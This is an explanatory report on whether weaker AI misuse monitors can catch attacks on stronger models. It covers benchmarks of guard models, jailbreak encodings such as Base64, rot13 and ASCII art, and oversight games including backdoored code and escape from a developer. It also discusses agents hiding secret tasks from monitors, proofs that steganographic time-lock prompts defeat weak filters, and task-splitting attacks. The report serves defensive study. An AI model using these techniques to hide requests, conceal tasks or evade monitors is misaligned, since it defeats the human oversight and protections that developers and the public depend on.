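The comprehensibility argument assumes that the monitor decodes text at least as well as the target. Developers often choose a weaker monitor because one as capable as the target is expensive and slow. A commenter on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post about a comparison of monitors, pointed out that using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles the computing cost. The researchers replied that a smaller model from the same developer would probably add only about 10%, though they hadn't tested this.

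*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measured the price and delay of different monitors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds to check a response and cost $0.95 per 1,000 responses. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model built to detect harmful content, took 0.13 seconds and cost about $0.09 per 1,000, or $0.01 when it processed responses in batches. A cascade saves money by passing only suspicious traffic to a larger monitor, but it still depends on a small monitor for the first check.

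Researchers usually express the capability gap between two models as a difference in benchmark scores, but the same difference can mean different things. A model that improves from 50% to 60% eliminates a fifth of its mistakes, while one that improves from 89% to 99% eliminates about nine tenths. Some researchers therefore convert each score *p* to its logit, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], before subtracting. The gap is then 0.4 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

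A developer can't tell from a general score whether a monitor can read a particular text. GPT-5 is more advanced than GPT-4.1 but was much worse at reading Anwar and colleagues' cipher.

### Commercial filters and plainly prompted models

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested five monitors that anyone could buy or download, along with six general-purpose models. Its benchmark, BELLS, sorts prompts by harmfulness (benign, borderline or harmful) and by adversariality (whether the request is made directly or wrapped in a jailbreak). Using both measures helps to distinguish a monitor that understands requests from one that only recognises what jailbreaks look like. The second kind would also flag a request for a pancake recipe if it were worded like a jailbreak.

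Mariaccia and colleagues collected 990 direct prompts, split evenly across three levels of harmfulness, and made more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of them. Some versions changed the characters, as rot13 does, some put the request into a story or role, and some came from a model that refined the wording automatically. The general-purpose models received only a simple instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

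| Monitor | Direct harmful requests caught | Harmful jailbreaks caught | Direct harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Grok 2 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
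| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

The paper's summary appears to have the two detection columns swapped. The order used here fits the paper's separate results for direct requests in each category of harm.

All six general-purpose models beat all five specialised monitors on the overall score, which gives half its weight to avoiding false positives and a quarter to each kind of detection. GPT-4 scored 0.926 and the best specialised monitor, NeMo, scored 0.820, but Mistral Large was only just ahead of NeMo, with 0.825. GPT-4 may have had a slight advantage because it had helped to label the prompts. The commenter on the blog post suspected that the harmless prompts were too obviously harmless to show how often general-purpose models raise false alarms.

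LLM Guard and Prompt Guard missed nearly all the direct requests, but a target will usually refuse a plainly harmful question without a monitor's help. LLM Guard also caught none of the requests in Base64, which is more serious because GPT-4 could already follow that encoding in Wei and colleagues' tests.

NeMo runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, with a more elaborate prompt. It caught about as many direct harmful requests as GPT-4 but flagged more than twelve times as many harmless ones. The difference in prompts, as well as the weaker model, may explain the extra false alarms.

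Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answered questions they had themselves classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved inconsistently on about 30% of prompts and Mistral Large on more than 50%, though these figures include prompts that a model classified as harmless but refused. This supports the comprehensibility argument, because a copy of the target can recognise harmful requests that the target would fulfil. In a small trial with 100 prompts, a vote among three different models caught 94% of the harmful ones, compared with 90% for the best single model.

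### Does a larger monitor catch more?

Mariaccia and colleagues ran their tests in early 2025, and specialised monitors have improved since. For BELLS-O, the successor to BELLS, Waibl and colleagues tested 33 monitors from 17 developers. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of direct harmful requests and flagged no harmless requests. The much larger gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model, caught 93.5%, and Ministral 3B, which has only 3 billion parameters, caught 92.9%. None of the differences between these detection rates was statistically significant, so a small monitor can be good enough when the request is in plain language.

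Jailbreaks were harder for the specialised monitors. When Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in jailbreaks, the median specialised monitor flagged 50.4% of them, compared with 14.2% for the median general-purpose model. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones.

Waibl and colleagues concluded that a more capable model from the same family mostly raises fewer false alarms and doesn't catch more attacks. These are three of the pairs they compared:

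| Monitor | Harmful jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 74.4% | 29.3% | 45.1 points |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% | 58.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 25.6% | 51.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 63.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 74.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 73.9 points |

A monitor that flags prompts at random scores zero in the last column, however many it flags, so the column measures how well a monitor tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. The larger Ministral and the newer Claude were clearly better at this than the models they were paired with, while the two GPT models were about equal. Ministral 14B caught fewer attacks than the smaller Ministral because it flagged fewer prompts of every kind. In a fourth pair, gpt-oss-120b caught 88.2% of attacks and gpt-oss-20b caught 67.3%,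 though the larger model also raised more false alarms.

When harmful requests were written in ASCII art, which draws letters out of ordinary characters, 17 of the 19 monitors tested caught fewer than half of them, and the median general-purpose model caught 10.1%. But a missed request does harm only if the target can read it. Waibl and colleagues didn't test whether any target could, because they think a monitor should block anything that might be dangerous.

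Among specialised monitors, size is a poor guide to quality:

- *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that increasing a monitor from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters raised its average recall, the share of cases it identifies, from 90.5% to 92.2%.
- *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a monitor with 0.3 billion parameters that outperformed the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, and attributes such results to better data and training.
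- In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma was right 62.4% of the time and the 9-billion-parameter version only 54.7%.

In the last of these studies, all ten monitors also did worse on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. A small monitor's high score may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the test.

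### The gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how jailbreaking depends on the abilities of the attacker and the target. They used language models without safety training as attackers and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to philosophy.

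The capability gap δ is the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's. For most targets, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. With the median parameters, it is

success rate = σ(1.73δ − 0.79),

where σ is the same squeezing function that a probe uses. If attacker and target both score 50%, the formula predicts success on 31% of requests. An attacker that scores 73% against a target that scores 50% succeeds on 72%, and with the scores reversed, success falls to 8%. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores would suggest, perhaps because of their safety training. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake people.

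No monitor took part in these contests, so we can't use the formula to predict how many attacks a weak monitor will miss. We also can't learn much from it about decoding, because the attackers mostly used persuasion, role-play and rewording, which even weak targets could read. More capable targets resisted these attacks better. Ability had the opposite effect with the Base64 attack, which mostly failed on the model that was too weak to understand it.

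The results give some reason to worry about weak monitors. If a capable attacker can persuade a weaker target to do something, it may also be able to persuade a weaker monitor to approve it. But the same text has to work on both, and an argument that persuades a chatbot to answer might not persuade a monitor that the answer is harmless.

Each attack in the study used a model as a judge to rate the target's responses, and the ratings of more capable judges agreed more closely with those of an independent judge of harmfulness. So general ability seems to help a model recognise harmful content, at least when the model can read it.

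### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did include an overseer. They had a "Guard" play games against a "Houdini", a model trying to get past it, and gave each an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it 9%.

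These ratings measure skill at a particular game. Engels and colleagues relate them to a model's general rating *g*, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, as follows:

- Up to a threshold *g*₁, the model is hopeless at the game and its skill stays at a minimum, *E*₁.
- Between *g*₁ and a second threshold *g*₂, its skill rises in a straight line: *E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁).
- Above *g*₂, further ability doesn't help.

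The slope α determines how much a general gap matters in the game. If α is 0.5 for both players and their skill lines coincide, a Guard that is 400 points weaker in general is 200 points weaker in the game and wins 24% of the time.

If decoding follows the same pattern, a monitor may not need to be as capable as the target. Once both can read rot13 perfectly, an attacker who uses rot13 gains no advantage from the target's greater ability.

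Engels and colleagues tested four games. They also estimated how well oversight would work if it were "nested", with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have an 80% chance would both succeed 64% of the time. The last column gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 general points, using the best number of steps.

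| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid being identified by five villagers | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Convince a judge of its side | Only Guards improve | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from its developer in a simulated story | Only Guards improve | 9.4% |

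The figure for Debate is hardly better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Backdoor Code is closest to a monitor's job, because the Guard has to find something harmful in a text. Its estimate of 10% is bleaker than the results of the games actually played, in which even the strongest Houdinis didn't do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked as intended. They were no better at hiding the flaws that worked. The estimates also rely on straight lines fitted to the results and assume that neither side's skill levels off.

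### Noticing can be easier than doing

A weaker monitor may still catch an attack because recognising a problem often takes less skill than causing it. If the museum's treasure hunt depends on a difficult puzzle, a small monitor may be unable to solve it but can still detect that the chatbot is explaining the solution to a visitor. Guo and colleagues also found that most models can read a code more easily than they can reason in it, so a monitor might decode an exchange that it couldn't have written.

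METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) gives mixed support. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave agents an official task, such as looking up an election result, and a secret one, such as counting the odd numbers in a list. Monitors knew only the official task and had to spot signs of another in the record of the agent's work. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of records with no secret task, which makes the detection rates easier to compare than those in BELLS-O.

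METR found that the detection rate rose with the monitor's capability and fell with the agent's. It measured capability by time horizon, which is roughly how long a human would need for the longest tasks a model can complete. When monitors had no access to the agents' reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's helped predict how often the agent escaped detection.

The weakest monitors sometimes failed to notice obvious signs of the secret task. Others noticed the task but misjudged it as part of the official one. 23% of the records were too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo to process, and METR counted each of these as a miss. Most of the strongest monitors' misses were cases that METR thought a person would also find difficult, such as a secret task that took a single unobtrusive action. The sample was small, with six official tasks and nine secret ones, and few agents tried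 hard to hide what they were doing.

A weak monitor can do better with more information or time. When METR let monitors read GPT-5's reasoning, their average detection rate rose from 52% to 80%. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found that a weak monitor improved when it could think for longer about a strong agent's work, and that the extra thinking helped more if the monitor could also read the agent's reasoning. Training can also help. In *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection*, a trained 27-billion-parameter monitor outperformed the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

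Average detection rates understate the danger from a persistent attacker. If a monitor misses 5% of attempts at random, an attacker who tries 25 times has a 72% chance of getting past it at least once. The failed attempts would set off many alarms, though, so a developer who watches for repeated alarms from one user could intervene. An attacker who can find a monitor's blind spot may need only one attempt, which is why theorems about weak filters cover the worst case.

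### Can older models read newer models' reasoning?

In 2025 Fabien Roger, a co-author of *All Code, No Thought*, gave a 70% probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Pro would understand the topics in at least 99% of the chains of thought written by ordinary transformer models trained in 2025 and 2026. He excluded models that someone had deliberately trained or prompted to be harder to understand.

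Roger based this partly on quick experiments in which he trained models to write in unusual codes. In one code, each letter became a random name. Without examples of translation, the models wrote mostly gibberish, although they could learn codes that are common on the internet. He concluded that a model was unlikely to invent a new language during training, since it would gain nothing from writing in the language before it could read it, or from learning to read it before anything was written in it. A critic replied that the danger was a code that came naturally to the model, rather than an arbitrary one.

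The evidence so far mostly favours Roger, but it is indirect. Guan and colleagues found the reasoning of most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Over two of OpenAI's large training runs, they found no lasting decline in how well a monitor could use the models' reasoning. But their usual monitor was GPT-5, which is more capable than the three models Roger named. All their monitors were also OpenAI models, so they may have had an advantage in reading other OpenAI models. Outsiders can't easily run a fuller test, because some developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning.

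Guan and colleagues also set a harder task than Roger did. A monitor might understand that a chain of thought is about software tests without realising that the model plans to cheat on them. Roger regarded understanding the topic as a simple proxy for his main concern, whether a model could work out a complex scheme in its reasoning without anyone noticing.

Even if the prediction is correct, we could infer little from it about attacks from outside. It concerns reasoning that nobody has tried to make unreadable, whereas an attacker can deliberately choose a code that the monitor can't read.

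## What is proved about filters weaker than the model?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, no filter weaker than the model can catch every attack, however well it is designed. Tests can't establish this, because they only measure how often a particular monitor misses the attacks that somebody has tried. The filters in the proofs read prompts or responses but can't look inside the model, and the proofs assume that certain computations have no shortcut.

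### Puzzles that take a set time to open

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to open. Opening it takes a long series of steps, and each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers working together are hardly faster than one. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced these puzzles in 1996 as a way to send messages "to the future".

The maker multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and chooses a starting number *r* and a number of squarings *t*. The maker reveals *n*, *r* and *t* but keeps *p* and *q* secret. The solution is

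*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone who doesn't know *p* and *q* has to square *r*, take the remainder, square that, and so on, *t* times.

In a small example, *p* is 11 and *q* is 23, so *n* is 253. Squaring 2 ten times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 253 each time, gives 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. (The third is 3 because 16² is 256, which is 3 more than 253.) The solution is the last remainder, 71.

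The maker has a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, which is 1,024. The powers of 2 modulo 253 repeat every (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 steps, so the maker can replace the exponent 1,024 with 144, its remainder after division by 220. Since 144 is 128 + 16, the maker only has to multiply the remainders of 2¹²⁸ and 2¹⁶ modulo 253, which are 36 and 9. The product is 324, and its remainder is again 71.

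This takes eight multiplications instead of ten, which is a small saving. But the maker's exponent always stays below 220, however many squarings the solver has to do. For a million squarings, the maker needs 25 short steps to reduce the exponent to 56 and seven more to find the solution, 163. Two million squarings would double the solver's work but add only one step to the maker's.

With such small numbers the solver has shortcuts too, because anyone can factor 253 and the remainders repeat every 20 squarings. Real puzzles use primes with hundreds of digits. Nobody has proved that these puzzles have no shortcut, but cryptographers have looked for one for decades. A large quantum computer could factor *n* and open the puzzle quickly, so researchers have also built time-lock puzzles from other problems that may resist quantum computers.

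In the formal definition, the time needed to make a puzzle grows only with the logarithm of *t*, while the time needed to open it grows in proportion to *t*. The definition also requires that, for some ε between 0 and 1, a solver limited to *t*^ε sequential steps can't do noticeably better than chance at telling which of two possible solutions the puzzle has.

### A puzzle inside an innocent-looking prompt

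Theorem 1 of Ball and colleagues concerns input filters that are much faster than the model behind them. It starts from a model *M* that complies with forbidden requests, so that the filter is the only protection, and a source *G* of innocent prompts, which is a language model that writes as ordinary users do. The theorem holds for every such *M*, and for every *G* whose prompts vary enough. If repeated squaring has no shortcut, there exist another prompt source *G*′ and another model *M*′ with three properties:

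1. For every request on a list of forbidden ones, *G*′ can write a prompt that makes *M*′ respond almost exactly as *M* would to the plain request.
2. *M*′ responds to nearly all prompts from *G* just as *M* does.
3. No filter that takes far fewer than *t*^ε steps can tell the prompts of *G*′ from those of *G* much better than by guessing. Here *t* is roughly the time that *M* needs for each token.

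The theorem concerns only filters that let innocent prompts through.

As in language-model steganography, *G*′ hides a string of bits in its choice of words by using the string in place of the random bits that would normally determine each choice. A reader who knows *G* must be able to recover the whole string. Suppose *G* starts a quarter of its prompts with "Hello" and the rest with "Please". Two bits can determine the choice, with 00 giving "Hello" and the other three patterns giving "Please". A reader who sees "Please" can't tell which of the three patterns produced it, so *G*′ uses the remaining log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information to help choose the next words. By the end of the prompt, the reader can recover all the bits.

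If the museum's chatbot were *M*′, the attack would go as follows:

1. *G*′ makes a time-lock puzzle and uses the solution as a key to encrypt "Where is the prize?"
2. It joins the puzzle and the encrypted request into one string of bits, and uses those bits to write an innocent-looking message, perhaps about planning a visit.
3. *M*′ recovers the bits from the wording of the message, solves the puzzle by squaring *t* times, and decrypts the request.
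4. If the result is on the list of forbidden requests, *M*′ answers it. Otherwise, it answers the visible message as *M* would.

The string has to look random, because otherwise the wording would look odd. The number *n* is the product of two primes and so isn't random, which is why *G*′ includes only a scrambled and slightly shortened version of it. *M*′ then tries every number that could have produced that version.

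An innocent message contains no puzzle, so *M*′ decrypts it to random bits. If 1,000 out of a million possible results are on the forbidden list and *M*′ tries ten candidates for *n*, the chance that it finds a forbidden request by accident is at most 1%.

Marinov and Fitzgerald show why the filter fails by comparing three kinds of prompt: those that *G*′ writes from a puzzle, those that the same method would write from truly random bits, and those that *G* writes. The last two kinds have almost identical distributions, so even a filter with unlimited time couldn't separate them. To separate the first two kinds, a filter would have to distinguish the puzzle and the encrypted request from random bits, which takes too many steps for a fast filter. A fast filter therefore can't separate the prompts of *G*′ from those of *G*.

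The formal result is more limited than this outline suggests. The hidden message is very short, growing only with the logarithm of the key length, so it is more like the number of an item on a list than a written-out question. The filter's advantage over guessing is small but may not be negligible by cryptographers' usual standard. The cover message also has to be long. A secure *n* and the starting number have about 2,000 bits each, so at 1.5 bits per word the message would need more than 2,500 words.

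### Models that hold a secret

Ball and colleagues proved three more theorems about filters that act on prompts. These theorems defeat stronger filters, but they require the model to have a secret:

| Theorem | What the model has | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More time than the filter | Those much faster than the model | Secure time-lock puzzles exist |
| 2 | A secret key that it shares with the attacker | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist |
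| 3 | A private key that matches a published one | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists |
| 5 | A secret key for detecting a watermark | All that run in polynomial time and make only certain edits | A watermark exists that survives those edits |

A filter runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the key length. Some polynomial-time filters are far more powerful than the model.

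In Theorem 2, the attacker encrypts the request with the shared key, so no puzzle is necessary. If the attacker needs to hide only one prompt, a one-time pad is enough, and the proof needs no unproved assumption. In Theorem 3, anyone can encrypt a request with the published key, but only the model can decrypt it. The filter fails even if it has the published key.

Theorem 5 concerns filters that rewrite a prompt before passing it on. The attacker writes an innocent-looking prompt containing a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that shows which model wrote a text. The model responds harmfully whenever it detects a watermark, so rewriting the prompt doesn't help if the watermark survives. A filter could remove any watermark by deleting the whole text, so the theorem covers only the edits that a given watermark can withstand.

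In all three cases the filter fails because it lacks the key, like the warden in the prisoners' problem. An outside attacker usually can't use the attacks these theorems describe, because someone would first have to build the secret into the model.

### Responses that a stronger filter cannot judge

Theorem 4 (Theorem 2 in the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) concerns output filters. The filter receives both the prompt and the response, and may have more time than the model. A "harmfulness oracle" scores every possible response, giving harmless ones 0. The oracle represents what eventually happens in the world, and neither the filter nor the model can consult it. For every model *M*, there are another model *M*′ and an oracle such that *M*′ writes harmful responses that no efficient filter can distinguish from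 the harmless responses of *M*.

This time *M*′ hides the puzzle in its own response. *M*′ can make the puzzle quickly, but no efficient filter has time to open it. The oracle opens it and scores the response according to the message inside. If the museum's chatbot wrote a long poem and hid such a puzzle in its choice of words, a visitor who spent a month on it might learn where the prize is, but a filter with one second could not read the message.

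Ball and colleagues point out that the theorem matters only when harm is hard to recognise, because otherwise a developer can easily build an output filter. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. However, the proof doesn't show that such plans are hard to judge, because all the harm in the proof comes from an encrypted message. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 paper that restates the theorem, notes that the oracle considers only the response, whereas the filter also receives the prompt.

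Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion without puzzles in *LLM Censorship* (2023). Suppose the museum allows its chatbot to say "blue" but not "under the stairs". A visitor can tell the chatbot to swap the two phrases, then swap them back when reading the reply. Without information about the swap, an output filter can't distinguish "blue" the colour from "blue" the location of the prize. The same is true of every permitted response, since the visitor could have paired any of them with a forbidden one. A filter that has to block disguised forbidden responses must therefore block either everything or nothing.

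The argument assumes that the model can carry out any substitution the user asks for, and that the filter reads only the response. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this impossibility result doesn't apply to monitors, such as exchange classifiers, that consider inputs and outputs together. Such a monitor would see the instruction to swap the phrases. Even if the model encrypted its reply so that only the user could decrypt it, the monitor could still read the request, because the model had to read it too.

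### Programs that nobody can predict

Glukhov and colleagues also applied Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose the museum forbids programs that print the location of the prize. Someone could write a program that runs a second program and prints the location only if the second one finishes. A filter that always judged such programs correctly could be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

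Glukhov and colleagues note that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to real responses, which have limited length. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) establishes when a perfect filter exists. If a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the rules forbid. If responses have a maximum length, only finitely many are possible, so a perfect filter always exists in principle. It could be a list of the forbidden texts, though compiling that list might be impossible in practice.

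Amer and colleagues also show that undecidability sets no minimum on the average error rate. For any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden response and wrongly blocks only an arbitrarily small share of the permitted ones. This offers little reassurance against an attacker, who can look for the cases that a filter gets wrong.

Rice's theorem limits the target as much as the monitor. A chatbot can't predict whether a program will ever print the location either. If it runs the program for a million steps to find out, a matched monitor can do the same. The museum may not need a prediction, because software can check each line before the program prints it and block any that gives the location. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a rule against specified actions if it can observe and stop every action.

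### What follows for real models

The theorems of Ball and colleagues show that certain models exist, not that today's models behave like them. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that *M*′ is a new model built for the purpose, so it doesn't follow that an attacker can jailbreak any particular deployed model this way. An ordinary chatbot would respond to the visible message and never look for bits in its wording. It also couldn't square a number with hundreds of digits a million times without running a program. A filter that can't protect every possible model may still protect a particular one, so Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes too far in suggesting that the results should hold for any system that relies on filters.

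Ball and colleagues reply that the supplier of an external filter often can't inspect the model. The filter then has to work for any model, and a single counterexample shows that it doesn't. They add that in Theorem 1 any user could trigger *M*′, without sharing a secret with it. They warn against dismissing a weakness because it looks contrived. Experts had considered a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain a theoretical edge case before thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

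Attackers can exploit a gap in resources between a filter and a model without using time-lock puzzles. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers got forbidden requests past the filters of several deployed systems by disguising the requests in a way that the models could decode but the filters couldn't.

Theorem 1 shows that the comprehensibility argument needs its assumption that the monitor has as much computing power as the target. Without that assumption, a monitor may be unable to even detect that a prompt contains a hidden request. The theorem doesn't refute the argument, because a matched monitor has as much time as the target. Nothing in the construction is secret, so a copy of *M*′ used as a monitor could recover the hidden request just as *M*′ does.

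Ball and colleagues prove that a suitable ε exists but don't give its value, so it is less clear how large the gap has to be. For a model that takes a million steps, a monitor that takes 100,000 would exceed the limit *t*^ε if ε were 0.5 but not if it were 0.9. These numbers are only illustrative, because the theorem describes what happens as puzzles become very large.

Theorem 1 does not rule out other kinds of monitor. *M*′ answers the hidden request in plain language, so an output filter could catch the answer even though the input filter missed the request. A monitor with access to the model's internal states might also find the request there once *M*′ had decrypted it. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, and suggest that government auditors should have it. *Safety Beyond the Interface*, a 2026 paper on detecting harm from a model's internals,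 makes a similar case for real models, arguing that an attack has already succeeded by the time an external filter checks the response.

Other work from 2026 looks for limits of different kinds:

- *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) reports experiments in which some harmful responses remained with every type of filter tested. The researchers used keywords to identify harm, which is a crude measure, and the failure of particular filters can't confirm a theorem about all of them.
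- *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) presents an impossibility result for defences against prompt injection that keep the model useful and are continuous, meaning that a small change in the input never makes the result jump. A monitor that either passes a prompt or blocks it seems to fall outside this class.
- *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that a model can't perfectly separate instructions from data if it represents both in the same way. This limit doesn't depend on a weak filter. But it concerns whether a model can tell which text has authority, not whether a monitor can read it.

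### If the filter is as able as the model

Ball and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that the filter is weaker than the model. A developer with an equally capable filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. The developer would also have to make sure that the filter was safe, which is the original problem again.

Ball and colleagues raise the same objection to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who want to guard AI agents with a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guard must be as intelligent as the agent it oversees, and Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the agent.

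The dilemma is most serious when the model may be malicious, as *M*′ is. A copy of *M*′ could read the hidden request but might let it through on purpose. The comprehensibility argument is mainly about outsiders attacking a model that its developer trained in good faith. Such a model's weakness is that certain prompts can get it to comply, but a copy of it may still judge those prompts well. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer questions they classify as harmful, which gives this some support.

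The monitor wouldn't make the chatbot redundant either, because the two copies do different jobs. The chatbot has to help visitors, and attackers exploit its willingness to help. The monitor only has to decide whether the museum allows a request. An attacker would need a message that makes the chatbot comply and the monitor approve, which may still be possible. Marinov and Fitzgerald say that the theorem doesn't rule out an equally powerful filter, but that an attacker might fool such a filter with inputs designed for it.

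In the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. Their proof about input filters supports a narrower claim, that a filter without access to the model's internals can't be much faster than the model on the same prompt if it is to work in the worst case. The proof doesn't directly bear on how much a developer should spend on research or training, and it doesn't show that equal computing power is enough.

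A developer might not have to run a second large model at full length on every message. An honest chatbot working through a long puzzle will usually write a long chain of thought or use a tool, and the developer could give the monitor extra time when it does. This wouldn't work against *M*′, which attempts the same long computation on every prompt, so the developer couldn't tell from its running time which prompts contain a puzzle.

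## Does reading an attack mean recognising and stopping it?

A monitor can understand every word of an attack and still let it through. The comprehensibility argument holds only if the monitor receives the same input as the target, reading the content is enough to judge it, and the system acts on the judgement. Attacks in plain language can make each of these conditions fail.

### Harm spread over several requests

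Suppose a leaflet for the museum's treasure hunt says that the prize is in a room with a blue carpet and a clock. The museum wants visitors to search on foot, so its chatbot must not tell them the room. A visitor asks which rooms have blue carpets, and the chatbot lists rooms 3, 7 and 12. In a separate conversation, the visitor asks which rooms have clocks, and the chatbot lists rooms 5, 7 and 9. Both questions are ordinary and both answers are permissible, but together the answers reveal that the prize is in room 7.

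Glukhov and colleagues call these requests "mosaic prompts". They describe a forbidden text *w* as a set of permissible pieces *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ and a structure *S* for combining them:

*w* = *S*({*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ}).

The attacker gets each piece in a separate conversation and applies *S* alone. The impossibility result about swapped phrases doesn't apply to monitors that consider inputs and outputs together, but these monitors are still vulnerable to mosaic prompts.

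The attacker must already know the structure, which corresponds to the clue on the leaflet in the museum example. Anyone could build a forbidden text by asking for single letters, but a person who knows which letters to ask for already knows the text. The attack is therefore useful only if the pieces contain something the attacker doesn't know.

The chatbot never has both lists in the same conversation. The comprehensibility argument is right that a matched monitor reads everything the chatbot reads, but the monitor has nothing to flag. To recognise the attack, it would need more information than the chatbot has.

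Splitting a task works well even against models that are good at refusing. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues collected 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and small models can't answer. A small model without safety training broke each question into innocuous parts, sent the parts to a stronger model and combined the answers. With GPT-5 as the stronger model, the best version of this method answered 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 1% for asking GPT-5 directly and 19% for the best of four jailbreaks.

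The parts were also hard to detect. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The monitor Llama-Guard-3-8B scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on parts of split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

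*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit for services that let customers train a model on their own data. A monitor that judges training examples and conversations one at a time can miss an attack in which every example and conversation is harmless.

### Keeping a running record

A monitor can judge a user's requests cumulatively instead of one at a time, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight "sequential" monitor that does this. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on 582 harmful tasks that Chen and colleagues had each split into three to 13 requests. One monitor judged only the target's current message, and another judged the whole conversation so far.

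A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every message uses a lot of computation. Over seven messages of equal length, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 messages instead of seven, unless it can reuse its earlier work. A long conversation may also be more than it can read at once.

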